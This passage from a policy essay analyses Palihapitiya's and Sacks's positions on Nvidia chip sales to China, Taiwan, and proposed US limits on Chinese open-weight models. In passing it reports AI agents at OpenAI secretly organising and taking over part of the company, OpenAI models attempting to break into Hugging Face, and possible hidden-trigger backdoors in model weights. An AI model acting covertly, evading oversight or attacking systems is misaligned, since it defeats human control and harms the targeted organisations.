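Sacks's argument assumed that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips if Washington let them. But Beijing required import licences, and the first H200 deliveries did not come until August 2026. After meeting Xi Jinping in May, Trump said that China needed the H200 and also wanted to develop its own chips, according to a summary of Bloomberg Technology's *Trump Discussed Nvidia Chips With Xi Jinping* (2026).

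Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its third quarter shows there was real demand. That is a little over half of what the company billed to China and Hong Kong in an average quarter of fiscal 2025, though the fiscal 2025 figure includes gaming cards and other products. Nvidia then stopped shipping, although the rules still allowed the sales.

This weakens the market-share argument, because Beijing can reserve as much of its market for Huawei as it likes, whatever Washington allows. It does not justify the ban either. If China is holding back purchases by choice, its government must think that building up domestic chipmakers is worth some delay to its AI companies, and a US ban would also push it to build them up.

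### What Palihapitiya said about selling to China

Palihapitiya has made no clear statement comparable to Sacks's case. His best opportunity to make one came on 1 August 2025, about two weeks after the H20 reversal, when the hosts discussed an AI summit they had just held in Washington. Trump had signed three executive orders there, including one to promote AI exports. When Calacanis asked Palihapitiya for his favourite moments other than Trump's speech, he praised the speech and the orders for giving investors "a ton of runway". He also liked the discussion of energy and what Huang and Lisa Su, the head of AMD, had said about the market.

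Palihapitiya was commenting on a whole package of policies and did not single out China or the H20, so his remark does not clearly show support for exporting chips. His views on the 15% revenue share and the H200 decision are also uncertain, and his friendship with Sacks does not indicate what they were. He might have opposed the sales, since he had accused Nvidia in April of working against the national interest. But he might have accepted them, because he said in the same discussion that Chinese use of the chips "may be okay" if the government knew about it and agreed, and licensed sales to named customers come close to meeting that condition.

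### Huawei and the Chinese EUV machine

Palihapitiya has said more about the chips China makes for itself. In April 2025 he described Huawei as a "national champion" aimed at Nvidia. This partly supports Sacks, because it implies that Huawei is a serious competitor that should be resisted. But a national champion has state backing, so Huawei would still have the means to grow if Nvidia sold chips in China.

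He returned to the subject on 19 December 2025, after Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for one in 2028, though some of Reuters' sources thought 2030 more likely. Sacks called EUV "sort of the perfect export control", because only one company makes the machines and they are enormous. He said he had never supported selling them to China. His position is therefore to sell China some chips but not the machines needed to make better ones.

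Palihapitiya said people should assume that China had already stolen the technology. He thought a Chinese EUV machine would be bad but not the end of the world, because chip designs would change. The most valuable AI chips so far, he argued, concentrate on raw arithmetic, which requires the most advanced manufacturing. As companies use more of their computing to run models, he expected designs to rely more on SRAM, a fast kind of memory on the chip itself. He said factories could make these chips with older 14-, 7- or 5-nanometre processes. Such designs also demand much more of the software, where he thought the United States was "light years ahead".

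The transcript does not label its speakers, but he probably also said that China would need high-bandwidth memory for current types of chips, and named SK Hynix and Samsung as the memory's makers.

Groq's chips use the SRAM-heavy design he described, and Nvidia's deal with Groq followed within days. He may well be right about the technology, but he was predicting success for his own investment.

Palihapitiya drew no conclusion about chip sales from this reasoning, and it does not settle whether to sell. If China can use its older machines to make good chips for running models, withholding the H20 achieves less, which favours Sacks. But the same premise weakens the claim that China depends on American chips and would keep using them. Palihapitiya's description of a Chinese EUV machine as "bad" also implies that the block on EUV exports has been worthwhile.

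### Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Palihapitiya has made two claims about Taiwan that are relevant to the export controls.

He made the first on 11 July 2020, in the podcast's fifth episode. Two months earlier, Washington had moved to cut Huawei off from TSMC, its main supplier of advanced chips (Blank, *The Coming Chip Wars*, 2020). Palihapitiya said that for a China without those chips, "the most obvious answer is to invade Taiwan and take over TSMC", according to All-In Predictions' *WHO's incompetence, kicking off Cold War II, China's grand plan* (2025). Sacks said in the same episode that the United States should make Taiwan a clear "red line".

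Palihapitiya probably did not mean this as a forecast, because he also said that day that the conflict with China would be fought with computers and money, not guns. He was blunter later, though the date is uncertain. All-In Predictions (2025) quotes him as saying that China "will invade Taiwan" and that the United States would have to send troops because it could not make the chips it needed at home.

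China lost access to TSMC's best chips, but by November 2025 it had not invaded Taiwan. It spent tens of billions of dollars on its own chip industry. US intelligence believed that Xi had told the army to be ready for an invasion by 2027, but China's claim to Taiwan is far older than TSMC, so this is weak evidence that chips are a motive.

Palihapitiya's 2020 remark supports selling chips to China more than anything else he has said. If cutting China off gives it a reason to attack, then letting it buy Nvidia chips, which TSMC makes, weakens that reason. He does not appear to have made this argument himself, and in April 2025 he defended the controls, arguing that they slow China down.

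The second claim comes from the episode of 15 May 2026, and it is uncertain who made it. Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Says Taiwan Loses Strategic Importance In 18 Months* reports that he predicted Taiwan would matter far less as a subject of debate within 18 months, and that he said the United States was "one to two nanometers away" from making what it needs from Taiwan. But Podcast Digest's *Trump-Xi Summit, Benioff* attributes the 18-month prediction to Friedberg, who had argued in December 2025 that new factories in America and China were making Taiwan less of a flashpoint. Both men may have said something similar.

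Eighteen months from that episode is mid-November 2027. The "nanometres" in question are names for generations of manufacturing and no longer measure anything on the chip, so the claim amounts to saying that American factories are one or two generations behind. For the prediction to come true, several things would have to happen by then:

- Factories in the United States would have to make the generation of chips that new AI systems use, with few enough defects to be worth running.
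- They would have to make enough of them to replace most of what American companies buy from Taiwan. A single working production line would not do.
- American plants would also have to package the chips, which means joining processors to their memory. Much of this work takes place in Taiwan.

Blank wrote in 2020 that a chip factory takes at least three years to build. On that schedule, construction of any plant producing chips by November 2027 must have started by late 2024, so a decision made after the podcast could not add a new plant in time. Existing plants can install better equipment sooner, but replacing most of Taiwan's output within eighteen months looks very unlikely.

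Even if the United States had its own factories, the danger might not pass. Friedberg pointed out in December 2025 that the country would then be less willing to defend Taiwan. China would still be interested in the island, and at the time of the May summit Chinese state media called Taiwan the most important issue in relations with Washington.

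## The national-security argument: from winning the race to the dispute over open models

When Palihapitiya criticised Nvidia in April 2025, he assumed that the United States has to beat China in AI. He had explained why on All-In two months earlier. By July 2026 he was objecting to a national-security argument and accusing people in the United States of invoking China to protect the frontier labs from cheaper competition.

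### The supremacy argument

Palihapitiya's February 2025 remarks, which Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Chamath Palihapitiya* transcribes, are short enough to set out as premises:

1. A country thrives only if it has economic and military supremacy. Without them, he said, "societies crumble".
2. Technological supremacy is "the only thing" that underpins both.
3. AI is the technology that now matters most. He did not say this outright, but he gave DeepSeek as his example of a Chinese attempt at supremacy.

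He concluded that the United States is in "a very simple existential battle" and must win it.

The first premise is too strong. Only one country can be supreme at a time, yet Canada, where Palihapitiya grew up, thrives without the largest economy or the strongest army. He could fairly reply that Canada is safe because its closest ally is so powerful, but that only means some friendly country must be strong enough to protect the others, and parity with a rival may be enough for that. American society did not crumble when the Soviet Union roughly matched the United States in nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

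Parity would not be enough if a lead in AI tended to grow, for instance because the leader's models did much of the research for the next generation. A country that settled for parity might then fall behind and never catch up. This is a better argument for supremacy than the one Palihapitiya gave.

Palihapitiya's own example from April 2025, China's power over rare earths, counts against the second premise, because that power depends more on mines and refineries than on leading the world in technology. His other example in February was that Microsoft could not fulfil a $22 billion US Army contract and turned to the defence company Anduril. But both companies are American, so the case provides little evidence about competition between countries.

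He also said that the winners would be those who can "harness and govern" the best technology, which differs from inventing it. His position in 2026 makes sense only if winning means getting the most use out of AI, since a cheap Chinese model in American hands may then help. If winning meant owning the best models, an American company's reliance on a Chinese one would be a bad sign.

In his annual letter for 2024, published in June 2025, Palihapitiya used the phrase "Sputnik moment". The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite in 1957, and the United States responded by founding NASA and spending heavily on science and education. The comparison therefore supports investment more strongly than restrictions.

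### The Chinese models of June and July 2026

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged it probably the most capable open model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cybersecurity abilities on a par with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old.

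Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month later, on 16 July, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end programming, which covers the parts of a website that users see, according to 卜's article *硅谷知名风投家警告：若封禁开源AI，成本压力或致整个美股崩盘* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than the leading American models. In tests for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none, according to The Decoder.

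The White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training it on the stronger model's outputs. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that an official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, Kimi K3 is better evidence for Palihapitiya's 2025 theory about diverted chips than the revenue chart he used at the time.

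### What Washington considered

Officials had already considered four measures against Chinese AI models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively have cut off American access to their models without a licence. It also circulated draft rules under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Two security agencies considered an advisory discouraging companies from using the models. Officials worried about stifling innovation stopped all four.

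Kimi K3 revived the idea after some of its opponents had left the White House. The Decoder reports that five officials and industry figures told The New York Times the options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said publicly that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies that stole technology by distillation.

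The threat to Chinese models was therefore real, but none of these options was a ban on all open models. A White House framework in August stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after their release (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that, by mid-October, the government had not put any developer of Chinese open models on the Entity List over distillation.

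Palihapitiya wrote as if open models in general were at risk. This overstated the proposals, but less than it might seem. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. A ban on the Chinese models would have left American companies with weaker open models.

### The "China boogeyman"

In one of his July posts, Palihapitiya wrote that people were using a "China boogeyman" to protect the frontier labs' business model for the benefit of about 5,000 investors. The number is hard to check because private companies do not usually publish shareholder lists. It also seems to leave out everyone with an indirect stake in OpenAI or Anthropic through Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

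There is some evidence of lobbying. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source was anonymous and plainly disliked the idea. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with anyone in the administration. His denial does not rule out lobbying by his colleagues or other labs.

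Even if the labs lobbied, the threat from China could still be real. The officials who favoured restrictions also cited cybersecurity and theft, which need separate answers. Palihapitiya also has a financial interest, since his software company 8090 gains when models get cheaper.

### The price example

Palihapitiya's second argument was about cost. He wrote in July that closing off open models would leave American companies paying $26 to $56 per million tokens while their foreign competitors paid $0.50 to $1. The table applies these prices to a company that uses 10 billion tokens a month.

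| Price per million tokens | Monthly cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| $1 | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| $26 | $260,000 | $3.1 million |
| $56 | $560,000 | $6.7 million |

The American company would pay 52 times as much at the lower prices and 56 times as much at the higher ones. On an All-In episode later that month, Palihapitiya put the difference at 50 to 100 times. He used Coca-Cola as his example and predicted that the US stock market would crash if the government intervened, because investors would have to lower their valuations of companies with such costs, as 卜 reports.

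The crash does not follow from these prices at ordinary levels of use. Coca-Cola makes an operating profit of roughly $10 billion a year, so an extra $6.7 million would be less than 0.1% of that. To lose a tenth of its profit at an extra $40 per million tokens, the company would have to use about 2 trillion tokens a month, 200 times as many as in the table. A software company that runs AI agents all day could be in real trouble at much lower levels of use, and token use may grow quickly, but he was predicting a crash of the whole market.

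A typical company would also probably pay less than the high prices. AI companies usually charge several times as much for the tokens a model writes as for those it reads, and an agent working on a large program reads far more than it writes. If a lab charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and the agent reads nine tokens for every one it writes, the average price is $14 per million tokens, well below his range. Labs also sell smaller models for less and discount text that a model reads repeatedly.

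The models can also cost more than their low prices suggest, because a company that downloads one and runs it itself has to pay for chips, electricity and engineers. Its cost per token doubles if the chips are idle half the time.

Palihapitiya also assumed that the closed labs would not cut their prices, but competition among them should limit what they can charge. Removing open models would weaken the pressure to keep prices low, so he is probably right that prices would be higher without them. How much higher is unclear, and nothing he cited supports a fifty-fold difference across the economy.

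He also called the higher prices a military handicap. Half a million dollars a month is trivial for the Pentagon, so the cost argument is unconvincing. A better military argument for open models is that the armed forces can run them on their own computers without depending on a supplier or an internet connection. But they would want models they trust, which is a reason to support American open models and not necessarily to allow Chinese ones.

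### How close are the open models?

A price comparison is fair only if the cheap model can do the same work. Epoch AI calculated in spring 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its index of model capability, the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

This average probably makes the open models look better than they are. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar work.

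A model a few months behind the best is good enough for many purposes. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, while closed labs may pull ahead where they can train on user feedback. *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (AFP, in Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that many companies prefer Chinese models even though American ones are more powerful.

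Still, the cost of a finished task matters more to a company than the price per token. Suppose a closed model costs $40 per million tokens, uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, while an open model costs $0.75 per million, uses 300,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time. Each success costs $4.44 with the closed model and about $0.38 with the open one. The open model is therefore 53 times cheaper per token but only 12 times cheaper per finished task. If an employee must find and fix each failure, the open model becomes more expensive once that work costs more than about $7 per failure.

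These numbers are invented, and both models might succeed almost every time on easy tasks, where Palihapitiya's argument is strongest. On difficult work, where mistakes are expensive, a company could not reliably estimate its savings from his price per token.

### The case for restrictions

Chinese models pose different risks depending on how people use them. If a company sends its data to a service in China, the Chinese government may be able to obtain it. Running the downloaded weights on American servers avoids this, but a developer could still have trained the model to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger, and inspecting the weights can't reliably rule that out. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 on safeguards and security were mixed. These are good reasons to keep such a model out of a power station's control system, but weaker reasons to stop a shop from using it to sort customer emails.

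Misuse is a problem with any capable open model, Chinese or American. A lab that keeps its model closed can watch for criminals and close their accounts, but no lab can do this once criminals run the weights on their own machines. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. According to The Decoder, the British AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

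Palihapitiya anticipated the argument about misuse on 30 August 2026, after the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an article about AI agents at OpenAI that had secretly organised themselves and taken over part of the company. Palihapitiya called the article "extremely meticulous" but warned that people would use it to start "Phase2" of a campaign to shut down open source (24/7 Wall St., *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used*, 2026). He expected them to argue that if labs cannot control their closed models, open ones must be even more dangerous.

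He did not say what was wrong with that argument. It has some force, because most people who download a model will supervise it less closely than OpenAI supervises its own. But the incident involved a closed lab's models, and defenders can use open ones too. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used open models to help fend off OpenAI models that tried to break into it in July.

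On 12 September he posted a similar interpretation of Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath reads Anthropic's AI safety case as a competitive moat play* (2026). The sentence he quoted does not mention open source. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would hold back the leading closed labs first and let open developers catch up. His suspicion is more plausible if the rules impose fixed costs that only large companies can afford, or forbid releasing the weights of models above some level of capability.

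Copying is the complaint most specific to the Chinese labs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of extracting Claude's capabilities through distillation. PBS reports that Anthropic considered the technique generally legitimate but objected to competitors using it to acquire powerful capabilities at "a fraction of the cost". This commercial complaint also bears on national security, because frontier labs pay for new models partly with revenue from existing ones. If others can copy a model within months and sell it cheaply, the American lead becomes harder to finance.

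Palihapitiya came closest to answering the accusation of copying when he argued on the July podcast that a ban would eventually cause the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI to collapse, because their revenue would depend on regulation that applied in only one market. This is a good point about foreign customers, who could keep buying the cheaper models, but it does not answer the accusation, and he does not appear to have done so elsewhere. Better defences against distillation, such as those Anthropic introduced in October, would address the copying without taking models away from American companies.

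### Sacks on open models

Sacks and Palihapitiya agreed about open models, but for somewhat different reasons. On 19 July Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly" in revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. He also argued that week that gatekeeping models does not work. The administration had just begun to decide which companies got early access to the newest closed models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), although a White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

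On the podcast, Sacks said Anthropic's lobbying for protection from its competitors was disgusting. He was mostly concerned with competition among American developers and the danger that large companies would write their own rules. Palihapitiya talked more about the companies that buy AI.

Sacks's position fits awkwardly with his case for selling chips. In May 2025 he warned that DeepSeek's models running on Huawei's chips might become the world standard. If American companies build their products on Kimi or GLM, they help make Chinese models the standard, even if those models run on Nvidia chips. He can answer that a US ban would not stop other countries from adopting them, and that the United States needs better open models of its own.

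### Tracing chips and leaving models open

In 2025 Palihapitiya wanted the government to trace chips, and in 2026 he wanted it to leave open models alone. The two positions are compatible because chips differ from model weights. Chips are scarce, and two companies cannot use the same one at once, so if the United States withholds a chip, China has one fewer. Anyone can copy published weights at almost no cost, and no government can recall them. China would also keep its own models whatever Americans did with them.

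But the restrictions under discussion were meant to stop Americans from using Chinese models, not to take the models away from China. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that an outright ban would be almost impossible to enforce, since people can download the weights and run them privately. Large companies and cloud providers are easier to control because they have lawyers and government contracts, and most would probably comply. That weights cannot be recalled is therefore a good argument against trying to stop every user, but it does not show that a narrower restriction would fail.

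A harder case for Palihapitiya is an American lab that has built a very capable model but not yet published it. The government could still keep the model's weights from China by forbidding their release, just as it can withhold a chip. His February 2025 argument would favour such a ban if supremacy means having better models than China. To defend publication, he would have to argue that the United States gains more from wide use of the model than it loses by giving China a copy. His argument about prices partly supports this, but it addresses what American companies save and omits what Chinese labs would gain.
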